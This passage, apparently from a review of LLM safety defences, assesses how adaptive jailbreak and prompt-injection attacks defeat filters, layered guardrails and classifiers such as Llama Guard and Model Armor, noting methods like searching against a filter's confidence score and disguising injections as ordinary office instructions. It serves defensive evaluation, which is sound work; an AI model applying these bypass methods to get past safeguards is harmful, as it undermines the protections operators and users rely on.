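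Nasr and colleagues deliberately do not measure the resources an attack takes. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That standard is sensible when one successful attack could do very great harm, such as helping someone build a weapon. For a shop's customer-service chatbot, an attack that takes a day of computing may not be worth the effort. An operator would need to know how many queries and how much time and money an attack takes, which an ASR does not measure.

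Combining defences can raise the cost further. As Wang, Ji and colleagues point out in their survey of guardrails, an attack has to get past both the filter and the model's own safety training. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. But the mistakes may not be independent:

chance of passing both = chance of passing the first × chance of passing the second after passing the first

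If the first layer misses 10% of harmful prompts and half of those also pass the second, the combination misses 5%. An attacker who searches against both layers together is looking for prompts that pass both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several filters combined. In *Blind, Not Weak*, combining SemanticSmooth with another defence gave the lowest attack success rate of any arrangement tested, but it was still too high for real use. Layers seem most useful when they fail on different attacks, and testing them separately cannot show how they will perform together.

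### Would a classifier do better?

Classifiers, the main alternative to intervention defences, do not change the prompts they let through, so they avoid the loss of quality caused by scrambling or rewording text.

Classifiers can also miss jailbreaks, even ones that aren't adapted to the defence. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten kinds of attack to 1,879 unsafe prompts, producing 18,790 jailbreaks. Llama Guard caught 81.6% of the original prompts but only 57.5% of the jailbreaks.

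Adaptive attacks were more effective against the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. One of these, Google's commercial product Model Armor, protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests. The automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score as well as its decision, which makes it easier to search for a successful attack. An operator could hide the score, but human attackers also beat the filters, with 123 successful prompt injections even under the strictest settings. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against less skilled attackers.

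These tests covered prompt injection, so they do not show how well a classifier would detect harmful answers to jailbreaks. A classifier that reads answers has one advantage over any defence that changes the prompt, which is that an attacker cannot get past it just by disguising the prompt. The answer must also be useful without looking harmful. However, it is hard to define what looks harmful. When Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to filter Llama 2's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64% of the answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.
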